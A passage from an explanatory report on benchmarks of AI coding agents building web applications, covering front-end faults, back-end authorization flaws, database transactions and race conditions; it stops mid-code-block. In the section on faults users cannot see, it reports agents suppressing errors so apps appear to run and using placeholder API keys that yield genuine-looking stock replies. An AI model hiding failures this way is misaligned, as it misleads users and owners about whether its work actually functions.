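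In March, the best of 16 models, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 61.8% of the tests, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 57.6%. Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), the leaderboard of 3 December, puts Claude Fable 5.2 first with 83.5%, followed by Claude Sonnet 5.5 (80.9%), Gemini 4 Neon (80.2%) and GPT-6.2 Sol (79.5%). GPT-6.2 Astra is sixth with 78.6%. The improvement is somewhat larger than it looks, because since 23 November a test passes only if every step succeeds, whereas 90% of the steps were enough before. All scores fell when Vals AI regraded the existing applications under the new rule. The order at the top is uncertain, because the leading models' scores had standard errors of four to five points in March and the test still uses the same 50 applications. The leaders differ more clearly in price, with Fable 5.2 costing $22.13 per application and GPT-6.2 Sol $3.23.

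The March results also show how much harder the job becomes when an application has to use outside services. The table gives the percentage of tests passed.

| Services the application needs | Applications | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 | Average of 16 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither email nor payments | 37 | 71.3 | 63.6 | 34.2 |
| Email only | 4 | 55.0 | 46.3 | 23.2 |
| Payments only | 2 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 10.6 |
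| Both | 7 | 29.6 | 41.6 | 13.5 |

GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell by more than half between the first row and the last. Two applications are too few to draw firm conclusions about payments alone. The applications with payments and email may also have been harder in other ways, since business tools scored lower on average than personal ones (19.0% against 43.0%). The gap may well have narrowed since March, since a model that passes 83.5% overall could only do as badly as GPT-5.3-Codex did on the last two rows if it were close to perfect on the rest.

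Tran and colleagues also sorted the failed tests by type in applications that started. Features the agent had left out accounted for 46.7% of the failures. Problems with logins and user roles made up another 20.4%, and 14.8% came from rules that blocked the tester from actions the description allowed, most often because the agent had misconfigured the database's access rules. Display or navigation faults accounted for only 6.0%, and wrong data or back-end logic for 1.9%. The remaining 10.2% fitted none of these groups.

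The display figure fits the common claim, but the 1.9% is probably too low, because the tester sees only the screen. The method also misses access rules that are too loose, since they let the tester through and the test passes, while rules that are too strict block the tester and count as failures. Tran and colleagues say they did not look for security vulnerabilities.

Models that used the browser more while building tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.72 across the 16 models), while the number of edits had almost no correlation with score (0.09). This agrees with the FullStack-Dev result but is weaker evidence, because better models may simply test more.

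An application can pass 83.5% of its tests and still be useless if the checkout fails. *ViBench* (Zhong, Vaezipoor and colleagues, 2026), from the agent platform Replit, therefore counts an application as correct only if everything works. Its tasks came from real use of 15 applications, and a browser program tested the results. The program agreed with human experts on 99% of 1,082 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a fully correct result on the first attempt in 46% of cases and GPT-5.2 in 42%, while no open-weight model exceeded 12%. Adding a feature to a sound existing application was easier than building one from scratch, but seven of the nine models did worse when they had to extend their own code.

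The second version, *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026), makes the agent build for longer. Its 17 products grow through 241 feature requests, and a browser agent tests them only at the end. The three strongest of nine models passed up to 98% of the 544 test plans but delivered a fully working product in at most 65% of builds. These figures are compatible because each product has 32 test plans on average. If each plan had an independent 98% chance of passing, all 32 would pass only about 52% of the time. Catasta also reports that over three releases of one model family, the rate of fully working builds on the public products rose from 3% to 53%, while the cost per build fell by more than half.

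### Faults on the page itself

Small front-end tasks no longer distinguish between models. On SvelteBench, which tests use of the Svelte front-end framework, 39 models scored 100% in December 2026. Larger pages still go wrong, mostly when someone starts using them.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cookie-Bench*, gave 13 models 1,000 requests for web pages, games and small tools, and graded only the front end. Their judging agent looks at the page first, then uses it while recording video, and only afterwards gives marks for function and appearance. In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a game in the style of Super Mario. The mechanics were all in the code, and the judge's first impression was worth 8 out of 10 for function. When the agent played the game, Mario could not jump far enough to clear the first gap, and the mark went down to 7. (A player might have taken off more.)

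The models wrote each page both as a single HTML file and with tools in React, a framework that builds pages from separate components. In React, 11 of the 13 models did better on static pages, which mainly present information, than on dynamic ones, which respond to the user. Dynamic pages need components to keep track of changes in one another, and the weaker models had trouble coordinating these changes. In plain HTML, some models did better on static pages and others on dynamic ones. Graphics and animation were a weak point everywhere, and models tended to fail hard tasks when the page had to remember the results of several steps. Simulations could look complete in a screenshot even when their physics did not respond to the user.

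Faulty code rarely stopped a page from starting. In React, 79% of installation failures came from the test setup, and most of the rest came from two simple mistakes: incorrect backslashes and imports of icons that do not exist.

Opus 4.7 led both rankings, with 83.3 out of 100 in React and 84.2 in HTML, but small differences between models mean little here because people and the judge agreed on which of two models' pages was better 61.6% of the time overall and 52.9% of the time on function. All the models date from May or earlier.

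A working page is also a poor guide to the rules behind it. Xu and Yu (2026), in *SWE-Recreation*, had five leading systems explore 54 real websites and Android apps through the screen, mouse and keyboard, then rebuild them. The best system fully reproduced 22.9% of the hidden requirements, which described multi-step tasks. Some failures occurred because the agent never found the behaviour while exploring, and others because it could not build what it had found. The shop's owner has a similar difficulty when checking the agent's work, because clicking around reveals only the behaviour that the owner happens to try.

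### Faults the user cannot see

In November 2025, Columbia's DAPLab built more than 15 applications with Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit. It sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. The last column below is a judgment, based on each example, of what someone trying the application would notice.

| Pattern | Example | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Layout differs from the request | A calendar shows its days in one long column | The fault, at once |
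| Lost track of the page's state | A task dragged down a list lands in the wrong place | The fault, on trying it |
| Wrong business rule | A discount applies to single items instead of the whole basket | A believable but wrong price |
| Mishandled data | An update uses the wrong one of a ticket's two ID numbers | Missing or outdated data, perhaps later |
| Failed call to an outside service | The agent puts in a placeholder key instead of asking for the real one | A stock reply that looks genuine |
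| Security hole | Ordinary users get answers from private administrators' code | Nothing wrong |
| Repeated code | Two functions each contain the same API setup | Nothing, until somebody changes one copy |
| Poor grasp of the existing code | The agent rewrites an algorithm that a library already provides | Nothing |
| Hidden errors | A summary fails and the error goes only to the developer console | "Generating…", indefinitely |

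The discount shows how a silent fault gets through a trial. The shop offers 10% off any order over $40, but the agent's code takes 10% off any single item over $40. If the owner tests it with a $50 teapot, both rules give $5 off. A customer who buys four $15 mugs should get $6 off but gets nothing, and may not know the rule well enough to complain.

The failed call to an outside service came from a journal app with a button for summarising the day's entry. Because the API key was a placeholder, every call failed, and the app displayed a stock sentence beginning "Today was a good day". A user who had had a good day might not notice the failure for some time. The same kind of faked reply appeared in FullStack-Bench, but here people found it by using the app rather than reading its logs.

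DAPLab attributes much of this to a mismatch between users, who describe what they see, and agents, which work on the code. It also found that agents tended to suppress errors so that an application ran from start to finish, which removed the messages that would have led the user or the agent to the cause.

DAPLab did not measure how often each pattern occurs. The layout problems are the most likely to have decreased since its tests, because DAPLab blamed them on agents being unable to see the interface, and the agents in Vibe Code Bench now view their applications in a browser. A browser helps much less with the discount error, because a wrong price does not change how the page looks.

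## Back-end services: validation, authorization and stored state

When a customer of the crockery shop presses the cancel button, the browser sends a request to the back end. The request contains the address of the order, such as `/orders/1042/cancel`, a token showing who is logged in, and perhaps some data, such as how many of the four mugs the customer no longer wants. The back end handles the request in about seven steps. An agent can leave something out at any of them, and the button will still work when the owner tries it.

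### One request through the server

1. **Parse the message.** The server turns the text into values that a program can use. If the code assumes that every message is well formed, a stray bracket causes an internal error instead of a clear refusal.
2. **Validate the values.** The code checks that the values make sense. Without this check, a customer who bought four mugs could cancel forty and get back ten times the price.
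3. **Identify the user.** The code works out from the token who sent the request. The login that hands out the tokens can itself be incomplete. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, describe an application whose login code looked up the email address and let the person in, with a comment reminding someone to add the password check later.
4. **Check permission.** The code decides whether this user may cancel this order. A common mistake is to check only that somebody is logged in.
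5. **Change the stored data.** The code marks the order as cancelled and puts the mugs back in stock. If it ignores the order's current status, a customer can cancel an order that has already shipped, or cancel the same order twice and inflate the stock count.
6. **Trigger side effects.** The shop issues a refund and sends an email, and other records may have to change too. An agent may remember the refund and forget to restore the customer's single-use discount code.
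7. **Reply.** The server reports the result. Code that returns the whole database record may also reveal the staff's private notes about the customer.

The shop agent's own test, which cancels one customer's order and looks for the refund, would pass with all seven mistakes in place.

### Logged in, but not the owner

The fourth step needs a closer look, because code can appear to perform it without doing so. Authentication establishes who the user is, and authorization establishes what that user may do. In an example from *Detecting Privilege Escalation in Polyglot Microservices via Agentic Program Analysis* (2026), verifying Alice's credentials is authentication, while checking whether Alice may switch to the developer role is authorization. The following code for the cancel button does only the first:

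```
def cancel_order(request, order_id):
    user = require_login(request)
    order = database.get_order(order_id)
    refund(order)
    database.mark_cancelled(order)
    return "cancelled"
```

The second line turns away anyone who is not logged in, so the code looks protected. But nothing compares the order's owner with the user, and any customer can cancel order 1043 by changing the number in the address. The missing check belongs after the third line:

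```
    if order is None or order.customer_id != user.id:
        return "not found"
```

It gives the same reply whether the order doesn't exist or belongs to someone else, because different replies would let an attacker find out which order numbers are real.

Security specialists call this flaw broken object-level authorization. It has topped the list of API security risks from the software security foundation OWASP since the list began in 2019, according to *Broken Object Level Authorization in the Wild* (2026). Monitoring traffic alone makes the attack hard to detect, because the attacker sends an otherwise legitimate request with a different identifier and the monitor has no record of who owns what, according to *Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (2026). A test with a single account cannot find the flaw either. The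 testing tool *AuthProbe* (2026), built after such an incident in a recruitment system, therefore uses several accounts and compares the replies with the genuine record.

Deng and colleagues looked for such flaws in 200 publicly reachable web applications made with Claude Code or Lovable, in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. LLM auditors proposed candidates, and two researchers confirmed each one from the source code and the live site. Broken access control, meaning missing or incomplete permission checks, was the most common problem, affecting 64% of the applications. It accounted for 339 flaws, 261 of them in back-end code. Deng and colleagues rated 215 of those 261 as high or critical in severity.

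The study traced 55.5% of all flaws, across all categories, to security rules that the user's request had left unstated. Another 9.3% came from protection that the agent applied in one place but not in others. In one application, the agent wrote a check for a new group of requests but left 11 older request handlers unprotected. The sample consists of open-source projects, some probably written by older models, so the 64% figure is a poor estimate for the newest agents.

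### Services built from a written specification

*BackendForge* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from July, gives agents the rules in writing, so a vague request can't explain their mistakes. Its 56 tasks come from real open-source applications, including web shops, a password manager, a forum and a booking calendar. For each task, the agent gets a specification of roles, ownership rules and side effects, and an OpenAPI contract, a standard file that lists the requests a service accepts and the form of its replies. The agent writes the service in Python, using any framework and storage it likes, and adds a Dockerfile, which contains instructions for installing and starting the program in an isolated container.

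The grader starts the service and sends it requests without inspecting the code. The contracts define 2,345 operations, such as fetching one user or creating a project, and the 7,890 tests make 24,798 requests. Five tasks also need an outside service, such as a payment company, and the benchmark supplies a stand-in for it. Guo and colleagues rewrote each application's API, login scheme and rules so that an agent can't pass by reproducing the original code from memory.

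A thorough set of tests can easily require behavior that the specification leaves open. For example, if a client deletes a record that doesn't exist, an API can reasonably return an error or report success. Guo and colleagues used three LLM agents to avoid such hidden requirements. A test agent wrote tests from the specification and the contract, and a review agent rejected those that went beyond the two documents, leaving 7,250 base tests. A code agent then built a reference service to satisfy them.

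After that, the test agent looked for gaps by running new tests against the reference service. The process discarded any test that the service passed. When the service failed a test, the review agent had to find support for that test in the documents. It rejected 113 candidates, mostly for reading too much into the task, making unsupported assertions or relying on gaps in the contract. For the remaining tests, the code agent repaired the reference service, and a new test counted only once the repaired service passed it and every earlier test. This added 640 tests.

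The percentages below are functional pass rates, and a service succeeds only if it passes every test. The numbers in brackets are counts out of 56 services.

| Model | Base tests | All tests | Cost per service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.4% (31) | 28.6% (16) | $3.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% (33) | 17.9% (10) | $5.55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21.4% (12) | 5.4% (3) | $2.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.3% (22) | 3.6% (2) | $2.76 |
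| DeepSeek V4 Pro, maximum effort | 32.1% (18) | 3.6% (2) | $0.09 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.3% (22) | 1.8% (1) | $0.77 |

Five of the 14 configurations completed no service at all. The added tests increased the total by only 8.8%, but they eliminated about half of GPT-5.5's successes and 70% of Opus 4.7's. They also differ in kind from the base tests:

| What the test checks | Base tests | Added tests |
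|---|---|---|
| Basic form of requests and replies | 2,636 | 0 |
| Validation | 2,248 | 144 |
| Authorization | 1,041 | 191 |
| Side effects | 709 | 120 |
| Workflows of several steps | 439 | 59 |
| Stored state | 177 | 126 |

Stored state initially had the least test coverage, and the added tests raised it by 71%. Authorization already had over a thousand tests but gained more new ones than any other category, so the code agent must often have missed permission rules in the specification.

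The tested agents failed in similar areas. Validation was the largest category of failure, with 23 failed outcomes for GPT-5.5 and 91 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek also had 79 in authorization and 74 in stored state. The services mostly ran and responded to requests but broke some of the rules. Syntax errors and missing operations were not the main problem.

The scores may have been lower because Guo and colleagues ran every model in a simple harness modelled on mini-SWE-agent. On another back-end benchmark, *ABC-Bench*, GPT-5 scored below 20% with mini-SWE-agent and about 50% with OpenHands, a fuller harness.

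### How small failure rates add up

BackendForge has 7,890 tests for 56 services, or about 141 per service. The calculation is the same as for the 32 test plans per product in ViBench 2.0. With an independent chance *p* of passing each test, the chance of passing them all is *p*¹⁴¹:

| Chance of passing each test | Chance of passing all 141 |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.99¹⁴¹ = 24% |
| 99.5% | 0.995¹⁴¹ = 49% |
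| 99.9% | 0.999¹⁴¹ = 87% |

Solving the same formula for the chance of passing each test gives a rough idea of how much harder the added tests were. There were about 129 base tests per service, and GPT-5.5 passed them all for 55.4% of services, which corresponds to a 99.5% chance on each test. Eleven more tests of that difficulty would have lowered its score only to about 53%. But only 16 of the 31 services that passed the base tests also passed the added ones, which corresponds to a chance of about 94% on each added test, compared with about 90% for Opus 4.7. The added tests were bound to be harder because each had already caught a mistake in an LLM-written service.

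The results are not independent, because one mistake can fail many tests. If the login is broken, nearly every test that needs a logged-in user fails. An agent that misunderstands who counts as a project member will probably get the permissions wrong for viewing, editing and deleting. Failures therefore cluster in some services, and more services pass every test than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, an agent could fail 1% of all tests by failing every test for one service in a hundred and passing every test for the other 99.

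Unequal difficulty among the tests has the opposite effect. If an agent always fails one particular test and always passes the other 140, its average is 99.3%, but it never completes the service. The table illustrates how quickly small failure rates add up, but it is a poor way to predict a particular model's score.

### Being told only that something is wrong

Guo and colleagues also gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a tool that ran the hidden tests during development. The tool showed whether the service passed and, if not, whether it failed while being built, started or tested, but not which test failed or why. With the tool, DeepSeek completed 7 of the 56 services, including the 2 it had completed without it.

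Part of this gain may come from repeated attempts, because an agent that can see whether its code passes can keep changing it until it does. The agent still failed on 49 services, sometimes because it gave up early. While building a personal finance service, it failed nine checks in a row, wrote "I've done everything I can think of" and submitted the service, although it had checks left. The tool gave the agent about as much information as a user who says only "it still doesn't work". Guo and colleagues did not test what would happen if the agent could see the failing request and reply.

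### Code that never starts

An agent can write correct code for a service that will not start on the server. *ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, January 2026) separates failures to start the service from errors in the code. Its 224 tasks come from existing open-source projects and cover 8 programming languages and 19 web frameworks. To create a task, an agent based on GPT-5 wrote tests for some of a project's API requests and then removed the code that handled those requests. Yang and colleagues kept the task only if the tests passed on the original project and failed after the removal.

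The agent has to restore the missing code. In 132 tasks, the environment (the language, libraries and settings the program needs) is already set up. In the other 92, the agent must also set it up by writing a Dockerfile. The tasks state their rules explicitly. For example, one asks for the code that handles comments on articles and says that only a comment's author may delete it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest pass@1 at 63.2%, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2 at 50.1% and GPT-5 at 49.4%. For the 92 tasks with setup, Yang and colleagues measured how many services started and how many of those passed the functional tests. Sonnet 4.5 started about 78% of the services, and about 80% of those passed, so it completed about 62% of the tasks (0.78 × 0.80). More than 80% of the services that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 started passed, but each model started fewer than half, so neither could have completed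 half the tasks even if every service it started had passed. The services they started may have been the easier ones, so their pass rates don't show that they wrote better code than Sonnet 4.5.

The kind of mistake also changed with the strength of the model. The small Qwen3-8B had 76 failures from missing files or folders, compared with 19 for GPT-5. GPT-5's most common failures were logic errors (30), in which the service runs but does the wrong thing. Results also varied by programming language, and most models scored zero on Rust. However, all the Rust scores are multiples of one twelfth, which suggests that Rust was tested on only about four tasks, with three attempts each.

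Setup seems to have been a smaller obstacle in BackendForge six months later. Agents also had to write a Dockerfile, but they mostly failed on rules and data. The models were newer, but the work was also easier to set up, because a new Python service uses whatever libraries the agent chooses, while an existing project may depend on old versions the agent has never installed. Vals AI still lists a related fault as common in its Vibe Code Bench runs. The weaker models often got stuck passing the back end's address to the front end, because they supplied it when the container started, but the front end needed it when the container was built.

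### Whether one failed test should count as total failure

All-or-nothing scoring can give an almost finished service the same score as one that never started. *Zero2Repo* (September 2026), which tests agents on building whole code repositories from scratch, shows how much this matters for strong models. On 17 of its tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed an average of 99.5% of the hidden tests and at least 97% on every task, but it passed all of them on only 11 tasks. The resulting score of 65% is misleading for a developer who could see the failing tests and might quickly finish the other six.

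Such scoring is also sensitive to faulty tests. A single bad test among 141 makes a service impossible to complete, and OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench found many bad tests. BackendForge's reference services prove that its tests do not contradict one another, but LLM agents also judged whether the specification supports every test, so that support remains unproven.

On the other hand, if the one failing test checks whether a customer can read another customer's order, the service exposes private data even though it passes the other 140 tests. An owner who never reads the code also has no hidden tests and can't tell which rule is broken. If the owner plans to put the service online without further checks, all-or-nothing is the right standard for permissions and stored data. It is too strict for details such as the order of a list, and it is a crude way to compare models.

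The developers of the web framework Ruby on Rails use a sensible compromise in their benchmark. Their *Rails is built for AI* explains that an agent gets zero if it fails any required check, and that one that passes them all earns further credit for optional checks according to their importance. BackendForge could similarly require its authorization and state tests and give partial credit for the rest, though somebody would have to decide which failures are harmless.

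### Results for newer models

BackendForge and ABC-Bench tested no model as recent as GPT-6 or Claude Opus 5.5, and scores on both benchmarks would probably be much higher now. In *Zero2Repo*, GPT-6 Astra in Codex passed every hidden test on 15 of the 17 tasks, and passed 99.6% and 96.3% of the tests on the other two. In the OpenCode harness, it completed 12 tasks. Opus 5.5 completed 14 in OpenCode and 11 in Claude Code.

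Small changes to an existing back end are close to solved. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave models 21 bug reports, security findings and feature requests for Writebook, an existing Rails application, and checked the results with hidden tests. Each model attempted every task three times. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 had each succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%). Kryukov and Petrov put the noise in these scores at about five percentage points either way.

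Kryukov and Petrov found that in nearly 80% of the failed runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, the agent changed the right files but changed them incorrectly. When Claude Fable 5 failed, it usually changed the wrong files, though it had few failures.

Two of the hardest tasks involved deleting stored data. In one, the agent had to erase a user's account in the spirit of European privacy law, and only 8 of 24 runs succeeded in August. Kryukov and Petrov say the task has "no clear stop line", meaning that the agent must decide how far the deletion should go. The other task, the hardest in the set, was to fix a bug in removing embedded images. The bug report described a visible fault, but an agent that fixed it could easily miss a second one behind it.

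## Databases: schemas, queries and simultaneous access

The crockery shop's database keeps customers in one table and orders in another, with a row for each customer or order and a column for each detail, such as an email address or a price. The schema defines this layout and can also contain constraints, which are rules the database itself enforces. If a constraint requires email addresses to be unique, the database rejects a second account with the same address, whatever the back-end code does.

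Agents often design the schema as well as the code that uses it. The agents that DAPLab tested created redundant columns, failed to update the schema when new requests came in, and misunderstood data models they had generated. If the shop stores an email address with the customer and again with every order, a customer who changes it may still get refund notices at the old address. There is little evidence on how often agents make this mistake. *Can LLMs Normalize Databases?* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as limited and introduces a benchmark of 3,275 samples for removing such duplication.

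Models also write code that depends on constraints missing from the schema. In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra a schema that lacked six natural rules, for example that an instructor may advise at most five students. For each rule, each model wrote a single insertion or update five times. When the prompt didn't mention the rules, none of the 60 answers included a check. A human programmer might have done the same, because a one-off command normally leaves such checks to the schema or the application. But most databases have no direct way to express a limit of five, so somebody has to write code to enforce it.

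### Queries, and what it costs to require a database

A query is a request to read or change stored data, usually written in SQL. Many programs contain little SQL because they use an object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that presents each row as an object in the program's own language and generates the queries. With either method, code can look right but return the wrong data. For example, when a program lists customers and what they have spent, the most common way of joining the customer and order tables leaves out anyone who has never ordered. With an ORM, a single line can also run hundreds of slow, repeated queries that are not obvious from the code.

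Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, measured how much such requirements lower an agent's success. Every agent had to build the same service, a small publishing site with articles, comments, users, profiles and tags. The written contract had 19 operations and never changed, but the instructions about how to build the service did. They always named one of eight web frameworks, and could add up to three further requirements:

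- **Architecture:** the code must be in four layers, each in its own folder, and each layer may depend only on the one below.
- **Database:** the service must store its data in PostgreSQL or in SQLite.
- **ORM:** the service must use SQLAlchemy (in Python) or Sequelize (in JavaScript).

The valid combinations gave 80 tasks, and each agent attempted each task three times. The grader sent 32 requests and checked 291 details of the replies. It also searched the code to check whether the agent had followed the instructions, and gave a score of zero if it had not. The table shows the average percentage of checks passed by the eight combinations of model and harness that scored above 50% with no added requirement. The last column gives the percentage of runs that passed every check.

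| Model and harness | No added requirement | One | Two | Three | Everything correct, with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands* | 95.6 | 97.0 | 87.3 | 78.6 | 8.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent* | 88.6 | 92.5 | 66.8 | 58.3 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.4 | 66.4 | 52.6 | 46.1 | 6.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent* | 85.4 | 70.9 | 62.9 | 53.7 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent* | 78.2 | 49.3 | 27.1 | 48.0 | 25.0 |
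| Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands | 73.0 | 51.7 | 42.7 | 27.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | 65.8 | 63.2 | 56.7 | 52.2 | 33.3 |
| GPT-5-mini, Mini-SWE-Agent | 51.7 | 46.8 | 27.1 | 23.7 | 4.2 |

*To save money, Dente and colleagues ran these on 16 of the 80 tasks.

The average loss was 30 points, or 40% of the starting score. Two weaker models did badly from the start. Qwen3-235B began below 30% and fell almost to zero, and Devstral-Small never scored above 7%. In the starred rows, the last column is noisy because each percentage comes from 12 runs, so a single success adds 8.3 points.

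Most of the drop in agents' scores comes from the database, although the paper's title suggests that agents lose track as requirements pile up. When Dente and colleagues compared pairs of tasks that differed in one requirement, requiring PostgreSQL lowered scores by 19.3 points, SQLite by 14.3 and the layered architecture by 9.1. Requiring an ORM lowered them by 1.5 points or less, which is within the margin of error, and GPT-5.2 did better when the instructions named one. Without a database requirement, an agent can keep the articles in the program's memory, where a restart erases them, so the starting score may measure an easier program that nobody could use in production. The agents used the database they were told to use, but the service then gave wrong answers. Ignoring the check for broken instructions changed no score by more than 2.7 points, so failure to follow instructions explains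 very little of the drop.

The choice of framework also made a large difference. Averaged over three models in two harnesses, agents passed about half the checks with Express (51.4%), Koa (50.7%) and Flask (49.3%), which make the programmer write out each step. They passed 38.4% with aiohttp, 31.7% with Fastify, 25.4% with Django, 24.2% with FastAPI and 18.5% with Hono. Dente and colleagues attribute the low scores for Django and FastAPI to hidden conventions, and Hono's to a compatibility adapter it needed in their setup. Results also varied widely between models. With FastAPI in the same harness, Qwen3-Coder-Next passed 63.1% of the checks and GPT-5-mini passed 21.4%.

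GPT-5.2 classified the causes of 222 failed runs by two of the models, and human reviewers agreed with 49 of the 50 classifications they checked. About 71% of the failures were logic errors, in which the service started and then behaved incorrectly. Data-layer defects, meaning queries that return the wrong rows and database or ORM calls that crash, caused about 45% of these logic errors, more than any other group, and roughly a third of all failed runs. The finding depends mostly on Qwen3-Coder-Next, which supplied 137 of the 157 logic errors. Half of MiniMax-M2.5's logic errors occurred because Fastify rejects a certain kind of request if its body is empty.

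Agents had similar trouble with existing code. Dente and colleagues removed features from five working versions of the same service, each with a layered architecture, PostgreSQL and an ORM, and asked agents to restore them. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 50% of the 20 tasks in one harness and 55% in the other, and no other model reached 50%. GPT-5.2 dates from 2025, and newer agents are probably much better at this. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 83.5% on Vibe Code Bench, where agents also had a database, and that score would be hard to reach with error rates like these.

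### Questions in plain language

The shop's owner might also want to ask the database a question directly, such as "How much did we sell last month?" Turning such a question into a query is called text-to-SQL, and it has its own benchmarks. These usually grade a system by running its query and a human-written reference query, then comparing the results.

Writing queries for small, tidy databases has been easy for AI for years. XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* benchmark uses databases from real applications, often with more than 1,000 columns. A plain agent with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 25.78% on its 547-question Snow track. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) reports that an agent called QUVI had reached 94.15% with Gemini 3 Pro by February 2026. QUVI uses a newer model and also works from a prepared description of each database, which lists what the tables mean, how they join and how to calculate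 each measure. A business that wants similar results would need such a description of its own data.

The reference answers are often wrong. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had an agent flag suspicious examples and SQL experts decide which were faulty. They found faults in 62.8% of the 121 Snow questions with public reference queries, and in 52.8% of a 498-question subset of BIRD, another popular benchmark. These counts include ambiguous questions, so some of the flagged answers are defensible. In one clear error, a Snow question is about the weather near a point in the Persian Gulf (latitude 26.75, longitude 51.5), but the reference query swaps the coordinates and looks up a place in Ukraine. *GBV-SQL* (2025) gives a lower estimate for BIRD, with faulty answers in over 30% of a sample.

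These faults change which system ranks first. When Jin and colleagues corrected 100 BIRD questions and retested 16 systems, CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to first. QUVI's 94.15% is harder to judge, because Jin and colleagues audited a version that predates XLANG Lab's October 2025 update to its reference queries. If more than 6% of the reference answers were still wrong in February, QUVI must have matched some of the wrong ones.

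Besides the size of the schema, a second difficulty is that questions can depend on company rules the schema doesn't contain. For example, the answer to "How much did we sell last month?" depends on whether sales include postage and refunded orders. In *EntSQL*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,066 questions from real company records, and 96% of the questions need such private knowledge. The best system, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, answered 6.8% correctly from the question and schema alone, 15.9% with a long company document, and 21.4% with the few relevant rules picked out. On a sample of 212 questions, those rules raised human experts' accuracy from 33.5% to 84.0% and Claude Code's from 6.1% to 20.3%.

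Claude Code usually failed even when given the right rule, so finding the rule was not its only problem. The comparison with experts is still probably unfair to it, because experts who can answer a third of such questions without any document must already know something about the company. All the systems also scored near zero on finance questions, even with the rules. Such a uniform result can mean that the questions leave something out or that the reference answers are wrong.

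Older models performed poorly even when they could ask for clarification. In *BIRD-INTERACT*, whose tasks contain ambiguous requests and follow-up questions, GPT-5 completed 8.67% of 600 tasks in one setting and 17.00% in the other. None of these results is for a model as recent as GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.

### Changes that stop halfway

A faulty change can corrupt the data, unlike a faulty report query, which only reads it. Suppose the shop refunds a $50 order as store credit. The code adds $50 to the customer's credit, then marks the order as refunded. If the server restarts between the two steps, the customer has the credit but the order still counts as paid, so rerunning the job adds another $50.

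A transaction prevents this by grouping several changes so that the database saves all of them or none. A restart partway through then discards the half-finished refund. Agents often leave the transaction out, and tests may not reveal the omission because some database libraries open a transaction automatically. Python's standard SQLite library does so by default, but in its autocommit mode, which the web framework Django uses, it saves each change immediately unless the code opens a transaction.

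*Safe by Accident* (Mahmud, Rahman and Shahriyar, 2026) tested whether the code or the library was keeping data safe. Ten models wrote 9,100 solutions to 24 everyday back-end tasks. The researchers crashed each working solution just before each of its writes and reran it as an operator would, in both the default mode and autocommit mode. Of the database solutions that never left data half-updated in the default mode, 54% left it half-updated in autocommit mode. The share was 26% for Claude Sonnet 5, the best of the ten, and 77% for Qwen3-Coder-30B. On the refund task, every working solution was safe in the default mode, but 74% of them were safe only because of the library.

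About 12% of the working database solutions used a Python `with conn:` block, which can mislead someone reading the code because it looks like a transaction but doesn't open one in autocommit mode. Of these solutions, 73% were safe only by accident. Code that opened a transaction explicitly never had this problem.

The content of the prompt made a difference for some models but not others. The table gives the percentage of working database solutions in which at least one crash left the database half-updated in autocommit mode.

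| Sentence added to the prompt | Four models used through an API | Six smaller models run locally |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 78 |
| The code will run in production | 43 | 73 |
| Data must survive a crash, and rerunning must be safe | 27 | 52 |
| The connection is in autocommit mode | 25 | 74 |

The stronger models adapted when told that their code would run without a transaction, while the local models still relied on one. Mahmud and colleagues also returned 265 unsafe solutions for repair, with the requirement stated explicitly. The API models fixed 85% to 98% on the first attempt, so they can write a safe refund but often don't unless asked. Each solution was a single answer, produced without tools. An agent that runs tests may do better, but testing in the default mode will give it the same misleading pass.

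### Two withdrawals at once

A transaction protects against a crash, but it doesn't necessarily protect against another request. Suppose an account holds 100, and two requests to withdraw 80 arrive almost together. The code reads the balance, checks that it is at least 80, pays out and saves the new balance. The steps can happen in this order:

| Step | Request A | Request B | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|---|
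| 1 | Reads 100 | | 100 |
| 2 | | Reads 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 is enough, pays out 80 | | 100 |
| 4 | | 100 is enough, pays out 80 | 100 |
| 5 | Saves 100 − 80 = 20 | | 20 |
| 6 | | Saves 100 − 80 = 20 | 20 |

The account has paid out 160 and still shows 20, as if only one withdrawal had happened. This is a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which simultaneous steps run. Request B has also overwritten A's change, which database specialists call a lost update. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) gives a milder example, in which two requests each add one to a counter at 31 and leave it at 32 instead of 33.

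An ordinary test runs two withdrawals one after the other. If the account holds 100 and request A withdraws 80, request B reads 20 and is refused, so the test passes however often the agent runs it. B is wrongly approved only if it reads the balance in the few milliseconds between A reading it and saving the new one. Putting each request inside a transaction is not enough to prevent this, because at PostgreSQL's default isolation level both transactions can still read 100.

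One cure is a conditional update, which checks and changes the balance in a single command:

```
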